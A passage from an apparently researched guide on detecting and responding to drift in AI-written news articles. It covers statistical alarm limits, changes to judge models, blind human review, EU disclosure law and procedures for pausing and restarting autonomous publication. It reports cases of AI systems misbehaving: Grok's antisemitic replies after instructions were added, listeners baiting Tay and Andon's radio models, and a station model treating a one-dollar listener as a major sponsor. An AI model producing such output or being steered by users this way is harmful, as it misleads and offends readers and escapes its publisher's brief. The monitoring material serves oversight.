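
The publisher needs a lower threshold at which editors review recent articles and a higher one at which automatic publication stops. Nautilus Compass similarly sorts its scores into three bands.

C measures how much evidence of drift has built up, not how serious the drift is, so two limits on C, such as 0.05 and 0.10, would not reliably separate minor drift from serious drift. Even a score that stayed at 0.206 would push C above 0.10 after about 67 days on average, although the editors accepted most batches at that level.

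It's better to use C for the review limit and the recent average for the stopping limit. The site could call for a review when C exceeds 0.05 and stop automatic publication when the average score for the past five days exceeds 0.225. A five-day average will exceed the stopping limit nearly nine times out of ten if the true average is 0.230, but less than once in a thousand if it is 0.210.

Sudden faults need a faster rule. If the software stops sending the brief and the daily score jumps to 0.260, the five-day average will typically take three days to pass 0.225, and the site will have published 60 articles by then. A second stopping limit of 0.250 for any single day would usually catch the fault on the first day, and random variation would almost never trigger it.

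Omissions of required elements, such as an explanation of what parking charges pay for, also need limits. If an unchanged system includes the explanation in 95% of articles, the chance that four or more of the next 20 leave it out is 1.6%, so four omissions would be a reasonable limit for triggering a review. Editors can set a stopping limit without statistics by deciding how many readers they are willing to leave uninformed.

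### When the measuring tools change

A change to the embedding model or AI judge can cause a false alarm. If a new version raises every daily score by 0.005, the CUSUM alarm will go off after about 38 days even though the articles haven't changed. An update can also hide drift. If drift has raised the daily scores from 0.200 to 0.210 and the new version lowers every score by 0.010, the chart will no longer show the drift.

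A publisher that uses a judge model through a provider's API may not know when the provider updates it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 API endpoints over more than four months. The checks compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next tokens and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 endpoints. Two providers declined to give details when asked. All but three of the suspected changes involved open-weight models, so an open-weight judge can still change unless the publisher runs a fixed copy itself.

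The weekly check on a fixed set of texts will reveal most such changes. When the publisher knows about an update in advance, it should run the old and new tools side by side, because their scores may differ more on some subjects than on others. It then needs to rescore the reference corpus, the launch batches and the altered batches with the new tool, and recalculate the normal average and every limit.

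The publisher also has to recalculate C from recent articles. If C was 0.045 on the day of the update and the software resets it to zero, the site loses the accumulated evidence of drift, even though an alarm might have been one day away. Rescoring the last two months of articles with the new judge restores that evidence. If possible, the publisher shouldn't change the writing model and the judge in the same week.

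A broken monitor is harder to notice than a changed one because its scores may look normal. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of its verified public AI incidents as silent. It also warns that a system can pass the usual checks for errors, speed and availability while its evaluation software is broken. For example, if the site's monitor stopped receiving new articles, it might keep rescoring an old batch. The score would then stay at 0.203 every day and never trigger an alarm.

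To catch this, the publisher can send one of its altered batches through the whole monitoring process every week, without publishing the articles or adding the result to C. If half the articles in the batch are altered, the score should be close to 0.230. A score of 0.203 would mean the monitor needs repair and editors should read the articles published since the last successful check.

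## Human review

Editors can use a drift score to decide when to start reading and which articles to read first, but people still have to judge whether those articles fit the brief. Reviewers get tired, grow used to the prose they read every day, and can overlook a slant they share. A review procedure has to allow for these weaknesses and produce ratings that editors can compare from month to month.

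### Choosing what to read

Editors should read both the articles the monitor flags and a random sample of everything the system published, because the flagged articles reveal only the kinds of problem the monitor can detect. For example, articles on parking charges might stop explaining what the money pays for. If nobody had thought to check for that, reading a random sample might be the only way to discover it.

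Random and flagged articles need separate records. Suppose the invented news site publishes 600 articles in a month, and editors read 60 random ones and 20 flagged ones. If 2 of the random articles and 10 of the flagged articles depart from the brief, the best estimate of the failure rate is 2 in 60, or about 3%. Pooling the groups would give 12 in 80, or 15%, which is far too high because the monitor flags articles that look unusual.

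Reviewers also need something to compare each article with. The site can pair a new article with a held-out approved article on the same subject, remove the dates and bylines, and put the two in random order. The reviewer then picks the one that follows the brief better, without knowing which is new or whether the monitor flagged it. Editors chose the approved articles for their quality, so reviewers may prefer them more than half the time even if the system hasn't changed. Drift would show up as a change in that rate since launch. If reviewers preferred the approved article in 36 of 60 pairs at launch and prefer it in 48 of 60 now, chance alone would produce a change that large less than 2% of the time.

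Reviewers should also read articles in small groups, such as five recent articles on housing next to five approved ones. One report on an eviction that quotes only the landlord may be reasonable if the tenant refused to talk, but five in a row are a pattern.

### What to ask

A general question such as "Is this article all right?" mixes up style, viewpoint and the reviewer's own opinions. Separate questions work better:

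| Part of the brief | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Does this read like the approved articles? | 1 to 5, with the phrases that decided it |
| Viewpoint | What position does it take on the charges? | −2 (against) to +2 (in favour) |
| Viewpoint | Whose case gets the most space? | Name of the group |
| Viewpoint | Does it include everything the brief requires? | Yes or no, with what is missing |

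Reviewers answer the viewpoint questions by describing the article's viewpoint, whether or not they approve of it. A reviewer who hates parking charges can still recognise an article that supports them. The editor then compares the answers with the brief, so a tenants' column that strongly favours tenants passes.

At least two people with different politics should answer. They should record their answers separately before discussing the article, or the most confident person may decide the answer for everyone.

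The publisher needs a rule for handling disagreements between reviewers before the first one happens. For example, it could average two ratings that differ by one point and send anything further apart to a third reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier answers. If the reviewers disagree about what the brief means, the person responsible for the brief should decide and add the decision to it, so that reviewers don't repeat the same dispute over later articles.

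The written record should include the article exactly as the reviewers saw it, the version of the brief, each reviewer's original answers, the time they spent, and the final decision. It should also include whether the article was selected at random or flagged. Corrections should go in as new entries so nobody can overwrite an old judgement.

### Measuring agreement

Two reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither is paying attention. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure devised by the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, allows for this:

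alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two reviewers each pass or fail ten articles. They both pass seven, both fail one, and disagree about the other two, so the observed disagreement is 0.20. Between them they gave 16 passes and 4 fails. If someone drew two of those 20 ratings at random, the chance that they would differ is

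2 × 16 × 4 / (20 × 19) = 0.34

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.34 = 0.41, although the reviewers agreed on 80% of the articles. If they had both passed the same four articles and both failed another four, alpha would be 0.62 with the same 80% agreement, because chance agreement is less likely when passes and fails are equally common. Krippendorff usually advises relying on ratings with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80.

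Alpha can be low even when reviewers almost always agree, if very few articles fail. If two reviewers pass the same 59 of 60 articles and disagree about the last, alpha is exactly 0. The site should therefore calculate alpha on a special set in which about half the articles break the brief, such as articles written with one rule removed. For ratings on a scale, alpha can use squared differences, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

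Alpha is more useful when calculated separately for each question. If reviewers agree about style but not viewpoint, the brief probably describes the voice clearly and the outlook vaguely. Even when agreement is high, the ratings may be wrong, because two reviewers with the same politics may miss the same slant.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers check 60 randomly chosen articles and pass them all. If 5% of the site's output violated the brief, the chance of finding no failures would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The clean sample therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 5%. A site that publishes 20 articles a day could still average one bad article a day.

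If reviewers find no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of articles they checked. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean articles, half the site's monthly output. The range of plausible rates is also wide when reviewers find a few failures. Three failures in 60 articles are compatible with a true rate from 1% to 14%.

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they catch only 80%, the limit after 60 clean articles rises from about 5% to 6%.

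The sample may also contain very few articles that a particular rule applies to. If parking and other charges make up 5% of coverage, a sample of 60 will include about three articles on them. Even if all three pass, that is almost no evidence that the system still explains what the money pays for. The site can draw extra random articles on such subjects, as long as it weights each subject by its normal share of coverage when it calculates the overall failure rate.

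### Correcting AI ratings with human ones

An AI judge can rate all 600 articles, but its ratings may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human ratings to correct a large set of machine ones. For an average, the calculation is

corrected average = AI average for all articles + (human average − AI average for the sample)

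Suppose the judge gives the month's articles an average of +0.30 for their support of parking charges. On the 60 random articles, the judge's average is +0.28 and the reviewers' is +0.10. The judge is 0.18 too high on the sample, so the corrected average for the month is +0.12.

The benefit depends on how consistent the judge's errors are. If the reviewers' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 60 ratings has a standard error of about 0.10. If the gap between human and AI ratings has a standard deviation of 0.4, the correction has a standard error of about 0.05. Getting that precision without the judge would take about four times as many human ratings. But if the judge's errors vary more than the human ratings do, using the judge makes the estimate worse. Some versions of the method guard against this by giving the AI ratings less weight when they are less useful.

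If a judge rates every article too high or too low by the same amount, the error is easy to correct. Errors that affect only certain texts are harder to correct, such as GPT-5's leniency towards polite evasions or GPT-4o's difficulty recognising its own prose. If a system begins to evade difficult subjects, or its style drifts towards the judge's own, last month's correction will be wrong, so the site needs new human ratings every month.

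The articles that reviewers rate also have to be a random sample. If they rate only flagged articles, they will measure the judge's error on unusual articles, which may be very different from its error on ordinary ones. And the method only corrects the AI ratings to match the reviewers' standard, so if the reviewers have drifted, the corrected figure will drift too.

### Tired, deferential and drifting reviewers

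Fatigue depends partly on workload. Two reviewers who both read the same 80 articles a month, at six minutes per article, need 16 hours in total. One editor approving all 600 at that pace would need 60 hours and would be much more tempted to skim. Recording review times helps, because an editor whose average falls from six minutes to one is probably no longer reviewing the articles properly.

Reviewers may also defer to the monitor. If it has scored an article as normal, an editor may stop looking for faults. Hiding the scores until the reviewers have answered avoids this. To measure how strong the effect is, the site could show the AI judge's rating on a random half of the articles and hide it on the rest. If human ratings are closer to the judge's on the articles where reviewers saw its rating, the reviewers are following the judge.

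Reviewers' own drift is the hardest for them to notice. Someone who reads the system's prose every working day may come to treat its habits as the house style. To check for this, the publisher can slip 20 control texts into each month's reading, half of which follow the brief and half of which have been altered to break it.

Suppose the average style rating for the control texts rises from 3.0 in January to 3.4 in June, while the average for new articles rises from 4.0 to 4.1. The control texts haven't changed, so the reviewers have become 0.4 points more lenient. By January's standard, the new articles have become 0.3 points worse.

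The site can use the same texts to measure what share of faults the reviewers catch, such as 80%. Editors will recognise an article they rated last month, so the site needs a large pool of control texts and should repeat each one rarely. It also helps to occasionally bring in a new reviewer who has read the brief and the approved articles but not the recent output.

### Can editing restore the style?

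Reviewers who find that the style has drifted might try to fix the articles by hand. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can restore their own style to an AI draft. The 81 participants chose writing tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. Each wrote two texts alone. For four other tasks, they supplied the details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini model, and edited it for at least two minutes.

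The researchers compared the texts using LUAR, a style embedding. Editing made the drafts 0.55 standard deviations more similar to the participants' unaided writing and 0.41 less similar to AI text. But the edited texts were still much closer to AI text than to the same people's unaided writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. They were also more similar to other participants' edited texts than to their own editors' unaided writing.

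The participants didn't notice this gap. On average, they rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. Their ratings of individual texts correlated at only 0.24 with the embedding's measurements.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. Participants wrote alone on different tasks from the ones they edited, and LUAR is often more sensitive to subject than to style. Participants could also stop after 150 characters when writing alone, so differences in length may have affected the comparison. Baumler and colleagues add that LUAR may measure features that people don't regard as part of their style. In that case, an editor's opinion could be a better guide to what readers will notice, though the study didn't include any readers.

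The successful edits were often specific. For example, one participant reduced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Professional editors with approved articles beside them might well do better than people relying on their own sense of how they write. Someone other than the editor should judge whether an edit worked. If most articles need the same correction, fixing the brief or the context is a better use of the editor's time.

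Editing can also hide drift. If people fix every article before publication, the published texts can continue to follow the brief while the drafts get steadily worse. A publisher that edits should keep the drafts and score both versions.

### How publishers review AI writing now

Cleveland's Plain Dealer has two people check each AI-written story. According to The Spokesman-Review's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*, a reporter gathers notes and quotations, and an editor has an AI tool turn them into a draft. The editor reviews the draft and sends it back to the reporter for a final check. Most of the stories are short items from three suburban counties, where reporters are expected to file four a day.

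Current and former staff disagree with the paper's editor, Chris Quinn, about how well human review works. One told The Spokesman-Review that the stories have minimal guardrails despite claims of thorough editing, while Quinn says a reporter and an editor review every story. Hannah Drown, a reporter who uses the system, says she still decides what the news is and what the tone should be. So staff can control viewpoint and style as well as facts, but at four stories a day they may have little time to do so.

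Business Insider began a month-long trial of AI-written stories in late 2025. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that human editors oversee the stories but doesn't explain what the editors check. Business Insider also uses AI to choose links for five newsletters, based partly on clicks and other reader engagement, and an editor can change the selection before it goes out. That editor is well placed to notice if the choice of subjects starts to follow readers' interests instead of the brief.

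Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Opus 3, a model it retired in January 2026. It gave the model a newsletter, Claude's Corner, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Anthropic promised in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* to read each essay before posting it, not to edit any, and to veto one only for a strong reason. It also said it didn't necessarily endorse the views in the essays.

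This kind of review can stop an unacceptable essay, but it isn't designed to hold the newsletter to a particular style or viewpoint. Leaving the essays unedited makes drift easier to study, because readers see what the model wrote. However, Anthropic planned to experiment with the prompts, sometimes including past essays or news, so a change in the newsletter might come from a change in the prompts.

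Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, uses a language model both to write its articles and to review readers' corrections. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions after late April. By early August, 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. About 216 new suggestions arrived each week after April, or only about 3,000 in total, so much of the backlog probably built up earlier.

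About 97% of the suggestions were factual updates, so the queue was mainly used to check facts. The articles also seem to have stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the main text. Frozen articles can't drift further, but they can go out of date, and readers have no working way to challenge a slant that was already there.

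Grokipedia's log also shows why record-keeping matters, because anyone using it to measure how the reviewing model behaved would get the wrong answer. A mass rewrite in March apparently removed the passages that many accepted suggestions referred to, and the log then showed those suggestions as rejected. Nine of ten early edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales changed from accepted to rejected in this way, although the article seems to have kept their content.

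| Publication | Reviewer | What the review covers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Dealer | An editor, then the reporter | Facts; style and viewpoint at their discretion |
| Business Insider's AI desk | Human editors | Not specified |
| Claude's Corner | Anthropic staff | Whether to veto an essay; no editing for style or viewpoint |
| Grokipedia | A language model | Mainly factual corrections, with no decisions found after late April 2026 |

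None of these accounts describes blind comparison, reference texts or repeated controls. The reviewers might catch an article with an obviously wrong tone or slant, but there is no evidence that they would catch a gradual change.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when they use AI to write or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". According to ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Uses that the law authorises in criminal investigations are also exempt.

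The European Commission (2026) explained these terms in guidelines published in July. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health and the environment, both locally and nationally. The text can communicate opinions as well as facts, so the duty can cover a tenants' column. One example is an AI-written summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision.

Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds and uses that power. According to the European Commission, a spelling check, a quick approval, a written editorial policy or review by another AI system isn't enough. The person or organisation with editorial responsibility must hold ultimate legal responsibility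 for the publication, and readers should be able to find their identity and contact details easily.

Reading a random sample of articles is therefore a good way to look for drift, but it doesn't remove the duty to label the unreviewed ones. If the invented site operated in the EU and people properly reviewed only 60 of its 600 monthly articles, the other 540 would need labels. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

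The exception doesn't require anyone to check style or compare the viewpoint with a brief. An article could pass a careful factual review, need no label, and still be the fiftieth in a row to leave out the tenants' side. A publisher can qualify for the exception and check for drift by adding style and viewpoint questions to the factual review. That review also has to be the last substantive step, because the exception no longer applies if the software rewrites an article after an editor has approved it.

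## When to pause autonomous publication

After reviewers confirm that articles have drifted, the publisher has to decide what it will keep publishing while someone looks for the cause. It should settle most of this in advance, and include steps between doing nothing and shutting down the whole site. If those are the only two choices, the editor on duty will probably do nothing.

### Four operating states

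| State | What reaches readers | Reasons to enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Every article; editors read the usual sample | The system has passed its restart tests |
| Sample more | Every article; editors read half of each day's output | A drift alarm goes off, or the monitor fails its weekly check |
| Hold | Only articles that a person has approved | Editors confirm an alarm, a score passes a stopping limit, the system writes one severe text, or the model or brief changes without approval |
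| Stop | Nothing | Nobody is available to approve articles, or the queue is too long to clear |

A hold pauses autonomous publication, but the system keeps drafting. Any trigger should move the system directly to the state required for that trigger, even if this skips a state, but the system should return only one state at a time.

The system should also pause publication if editors haven't confirmed or dismissed an alarm by the end of the next working day. Otherwise, it would keep publishing unchecked when editors are too busy to respond. The same deadline should apply to fixing a broken monitor.

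The publisher should list in advance what counts as severe text, such as praise for violence, an unsupported accusation of a crime or, in a tenants' column, a call for mass evictions. Software can check every draft against the list. If it wrongly flags one harmless article in 500, the invented news site will get a false flag about every 25 days. The site should therefore hold only the flagged article at first, and pause all publication if an editor agrees that the text is severe.

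The software can detect an unapproved change to the brief without statistics. It can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if even one character of a text changes, and compare it with the approved brief's checksum. It has to check the instructions the model actually receives. Checking only the stored copy would not have revealed the missing persona in Fraile Navarro's study.

The review queue can grow quickly during a hold. Approving 20 articles a day takes two hours at six minutes each, but nearly seven hours if a proper check takes 20 minutes. If the editors can approve only 12 of those 20 each day, they will have 40 drafts waiting after five days. That is more than three days' work, and much of the news in the drafts will be old. The publisher should cut the number of drafts to 12 a day before editors start skimming. If the editors still can't clear each day's drafts within a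 day, the publisher should stop publication.

A publisher can hold everything for human review for months if the output is small enough. At Radio Tel Aviv, a person reviews and edits every script for Odelia, an AI host with a two-hour weekday programme. Odelia went six months without missing a show, according to the project's own account as summarised by Shimabukuro.

### What a late alarm costs

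With the CUSUM settings from earlier, the invented site takes about 10 days to detect a rise in its average score from 0.200 to 0.210. At 20 articles a day, it publishes about 200 drifted articles in that time. If editors then take two days to confirm the alarm without pausing publication, the site publishes another 40.

The site could reduce the damage by keeping every article back for 24 hours, by lowering the CUSUM limit, or by doing both. The same approximation as before gives these figures for a single measure:

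| Arrangement | Drifted articles published before the alarm | Average time between false alarms | Cost on ordinary days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.05 | 200 | 938 days | None |
| Limit of 0.05, 24-hour delay | 180 | 938 days | Every article is a day late |
| Limit of 0.03 | 130 | 119 days | None |
| Limit of 0.03, 24-hour delay | 110 | 119 days | Every article is a day late |

The 24-hour delay does little against gradual drift because it holds back only the last day's articles, but it works much better against sudden faults. If the software stops sending the brief, the single-day limit will usually catch the fault that evening, before readers have seen any of the day's 20 articles. Waiting a day does little harm to encyclopedia entries and columns, but it makes a report on tonight's council vote much less useful.

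Lowering the limit to 0.03 saves more articles but causes about three false alarms a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. If editors respond by reading 40 extra articles at six minutes each, false alarms will take up about 12 hours a year. If each alarm instead triggers a two-day hold, false alarms will delay more than 120 articles a year. Sampling more articles is therefore a better response to a fast, noisy alarm than holding everything.

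The lower limit also doesn't suit a large set of measures. Ten independent measures would together produce a false alarm about every 12 days, and editors would soon stop trusting the alarms. Editors could reserve the lower limit for the one or two measures they care about most, such as the site's treatment of parking charges.

### What a pause costs

Andon's radio stations give a rough idea of how much listening and revenue a pause can lose. According to Shimabukuro's summary of the company's July 2026 update, Claude's station had about 11,200 hours of listening and $2,662 in revenue in the 54 days after its public launch on 14 May, or about 207 hours and $49 a day. At that rate, a week off the air would have lost about 1,450 hours and $345, not counting the effect of listeners who never came back.

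A pause also delays news that readers need. The publisher can limit this by having an editor write urgent items, such as road closures, and by holding only articles on the affected subject. If articles on parking and other charges make up 5% of coverage, holding them delays one article a day. But a narrow hold is safe only if the scores for other subjects are normal and the logs show that the model received its full brief, since a missing brief would affect every subject.

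The pause might also suppress a change the publisher would have welcomed. Coyotec, an AI system that co-hosts a Spanish-language morning show in Los Angeles, sometimes has to be told to stop swearing, but its human co-host, Geraldine Guzman, enjoys not knowing what it will say next. The Los Angeles Times' *An AI radio DJ has shot to stardom in L.A* (2026) also reports rising ratings. The brief and the monitor's limits for such a show should both allow for surprises.

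Ratings are a poor way to decide whether to accept a change, though. EURweb's *AI Radio DJ Warns Against Replacing Humans as Its Audience Grows* notes that the station can't tell whether Coyotec, Guzman or the pairing attracted the new listeners. Claude's station became the most popular of Andon's four, with 41% of listening time, and GPT's much calmer one came third. Claude's activism is unlikely to explain this ranking, because Andon had replaced the activist model in April, before nearly all of the listeners arrived.

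The person responsible for the brief should therefore read the changed articles before seeing the audience figures. If the change is welcome, they can revise the brief and the reference corpus, and publication can resume without a repair.

### Grok and the missing check

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. xAI attributed the problem to an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July that added outdated instructions, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI saw bad replies the next morning and began to investigate. It disabled the replies just over 16 hours after the update, at about 3:13 PM according to *groks instructies*, a web page that reproduces the company's posts.

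Severe posts triggered this pause, and readers helped find them. *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes a post in which Grok's account credited X users with helping xAI identify problems quickly. A daily drift score would not have found the posts any faster.

An hourly phrase count might have provided grounds to pause Grok sooner. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) says that Grok repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in one hour. If a phrase normally appears once an hour, even ten uses in an hour would be nearly impossible by chance. How much time the count would have saved depends on when the repetition began.

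A checksum on the model's instructions would probably have been even faster. If xAI's account is right, the model was receiving instructions that nobody meant to send, so the first request after the update would have failed the check. The update also went out late at night, which is a good reason to let software pause publication without waiting for an editor.

xAI had already had a warning. In May, Grok had repeatedly made false claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its system prompt. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the company then made the prompt public. This lets outsiders read the approved instructions, but they can't see what other code adds to them.

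Outsiders also struggled to judge how far Grok had departed from its brief. Law professor Nathaniel Persily, quoted by Stanford Law School, said it was hard to tell what counted as normal performance, given Musk's vow to build a chatbot that doesn't shy away from public outrage. xAI stopped the replies and apologised, which shows that the replies went further than it wanted. A written list of what counts as a severe text would have settled the question before the first bad reply.

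Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than a day after releasing it in 2016, after users baited it into making racist and antisemitic statements. Shocking posts attract complaints almost immediately, but readers are much less likely to report fifty calm articles that leave out the same fact. A publisher therefore can't rely on complaints to reveal gradual drift.

### Apple and Andon

Complaints were essential in Apple's case because the failure was factual. Apple's software summarised news alerts on iPhones, and in December 2024 the BBC complained that a summary under its name falsely said that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had shot himself. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps about a month later, in January 2025.

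A drift score would almost certainly have missed the error, since a false summary can have the same length, tone and viewpoint as a true one. Under the four-state rule, a false report of a suicide would count as a severe text and lead to a hold the same day. A same-day hold requires a way for complaints to reach someone with the authority to order it.

Andon was slow to intervene when its radio stations drifted, even though the drift was easy to measure. On 4 March, Claude's station broadcast a claim that the system was designed to keep it performing. Andon didn't replace the model until April, at least four weeks later. A daily count of the word "accountability" would have raised an alarm well before then, as would a check on the template that filled Gemini's sessions. Part of the delay was deliberate because Andon wanted to see what the models would do if left alone, but an ordinary publisher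 would not have that reason to wait.

Grok's station deteriorated so badly that Andon eventually paused it. Shimabukuro doesn't give a date or an exact trigger for the pause, so it's unknown how long Andon took to act. But the station broadcast typesetting code and a segment containing only the word "post", which even a crude check for length and variety would have caught.

Listeners caused some later failures. One paid Grok's station a dollar, and the station treated that listener as a major sponsor, mentioning them 131 times. Listeners also coaxed Gemini's station into playing a Nazi marching song, for which it apologised. A phrase count could catch the repeated sponsor mentions, but the rule on severe texts would have to cover the song. Nobody can approve a live conversation in advance, so a hold on a phone-in would mean replacing the live segments with approved recordings.

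### Finding the cause

Before anyone tries a repair, the publisher should save the full requests, stored memory, recent drafts, model version, settings and monitor readings. Restarting the software may erase the context that caused the drift, and then nobody can reproduce the fault.

The publisher can then give a copy of the system the same assignments several times, restoring one part at a time. Suppose the site tests 20 assignments on parking charges and gets these results:

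| Part restored | Drafts that omit what the money pays for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 of 20 |
| The approved brief | 17 of 20 |
| A context built from approved articles | 2 of 20 |
| The earlier model | 16 of 20 |

The context is almost certainly the main cause. If no single change helps, the next step is to restore two parts together.

xAI used a similar method, called ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each one does. The passage of its statement that Willison (2025) reproduces blames three instructions: to speak bluntly without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect a post's tone and context, and to reply in an engaging way like a human. According to xAI, they led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of its own values. Instructions can also interact, so removing each one alone may miss a harmful pair. Three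 instructions can be present or absent in eight combinations, which is few enough to test them all.

xAI made this diagnosis itself and published no results that would let outsiders check it. But the diagnosis fits the broader evidence that models pick up the style and positions of the texts they are answering.

### Repairing the system

If the context caused the drift, clearing it completely may remove facts that the system needs for ongoing stories. It's better to rebuild the context from source documents and approved articles, leaving out summaries written after the drift began, even if they look harmless. The date when C was last zero shows roughly how far back to go, and going back a further week or two is sensible because slow drift can begin before C starts to rise steadily.

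Adding a reminder to the old context is quicker, and it restored most models' manner in Ding and colleagues' programming sessions. But the drifted articles stay in the context, and Fraile Navarro found that a system can seem to recover when it hasn't.

If the model or brief is at fault, the publisher should restore the last approved version. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the publisher has to treat the replacement as a new system, with its own launch period and noise floor. The original reference corpus still applies because the brief hasn't changed.

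Other changes should wait until the tests are over. PolitiFact reports that Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the replies stopped. The replacement was already planned, but it left outsiders less able to judge how much of any later improvement came from removing the instructions. PolitiFact added that the factors experts blamed for Grok 3's problems seemed likely to persist in Grok 4.

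### Restart tests

xAI says it deleted the added instructions and then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. Any publisher should repeat the assignments that went wrong, but a repair aimed at those cases might fail on slightly different ones. The system should also pass the usual probe set and some new assignments on the same subjects. To pass, its answers should differ from the launch answers by no more than the noise floor, and they should include everything the brief requires.

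The next test is a blind review. In the earlier example, reviewers preferred the approved article to the new one in 36 of 60 pairs at launch and in 48 of 60 after the drift. The site could let the system pass if reviewers now prefer the approved article in 42 or fewer of 60 pairs. A fully repaired system, with a true rate of 60%, would pass about 96% of the time, while one still at 80% would pass about 4% of the time.

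Half-repaired systems are the weak point. If the true rate is 70%, the system will pass about 55% of the time. Doubling the number of pairs wouldn't solve this if the limit stayed at 70%, so the publisher has to return to automatic publication gradually:

1. Hold every article for three days. Editors should approve nearly all 60 without changing their style or viewpoint.
2. Publish five articles a day automatically for a week, on subjects that didn't drift, and hold the rest.
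3. Publish everything automatically for ten days while editors read half of it. If all 100 articles they read follow the brief, a failure rate above about 3% is unlikely.
4. Return to the usual sample.

If the old fault returns at any stage, the system should go back on hold. The CUSUM should restart at half its limit, and the monitor should score the unedited drafts throughout.

Coyotec reached live broadcasting in a similar way. EURweb reports that Coyotec began with scripted programming and went live only in May, and Guzman still supplies the news and topics.

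### Articles already published

A pause leaves the 200 drifted articles available to readers. Reading them all at six minutes each would take 20 hours. The publisher can shorten the review by starting with the subject that drifted. If the fault affects only the 5% of articles that concern charges, about ten need checking.

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists recent examples of how newsrooms deal with faulty articles, and most of them concern authorship. The *Financial Times* left a professor's column online but added a note that he had used AI to condense it, against the paper's rules. Cleveland.com removed a reporter's name from a story she hadn't written and explained the correction at the top. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing.

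Drift is harder to correct because each article may be acceptable on its own. The remedy should depend on the fault:

- If an article is false or severe, the publisher should correct it or take it down, and leave a note that says what was wrong.
- If an article leaves out something the brief requires, an editor can add it with a dated note.
- If the slant shows only across many articles, one notice linked from all of them is clearer than dozens of small corrections. It should give the dates, the subject and the direction of the slant.

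For example, a notice might say that coverage of parking charges between 3 and 16 June often failed to explain what the money pays for. A small shift towards longer sentences doesn't need a public notice.

The publisher should keep the original versions in a private archive for diagnosis, but exclude them from the system's context, the reference corpus and any retraining data. Otherwise the same articles could start the drift again.

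Sometimes the publisher also has to contact people directly. In The Contrarian's *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*, a writer describes submitting a statement against a media merger to an advocacy group, whose AI tool replaced it with a letter in favour. The group told her it had strengthened its safeguards, and the tool's survey now appears to be closed. She argues that the group must also check its earlier letters and ask participants to review what it wrote for them. This is one person's account, and the fault may not have been drift. Her demand is still reasonable, because closing the survey doesn't help people whose names are already on letters they disagree with.

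### Who may order a pause or a restart

Any editor on duty should be able to pause publication without asking a manager, and the software should be able to pause it when a score passes a stopping limit or a checksum doesn't match. At the hypothetical site, a mistaken pause delays about 20 articles a day, while failing to pause when needed lets about 20 more drifted articles reach readers each day.

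Restarting publication should require two people. The person responsible for the brief decides whether the articles follow it again, and someone who didn't carry out the repair confirms that the system passed the tests. Advertising and audience staff can explain the losses the pause is causing, but they shouldn't be able to end it. The writing system shouldn't have the passwords or software permissions to end it either.

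If the two people disagree, the hold continues. The person responsible for the brief should review the hold every week, so that it doesn't last indefinitely through neglect, and record whether to continue the repair, change the brief or retire the system.
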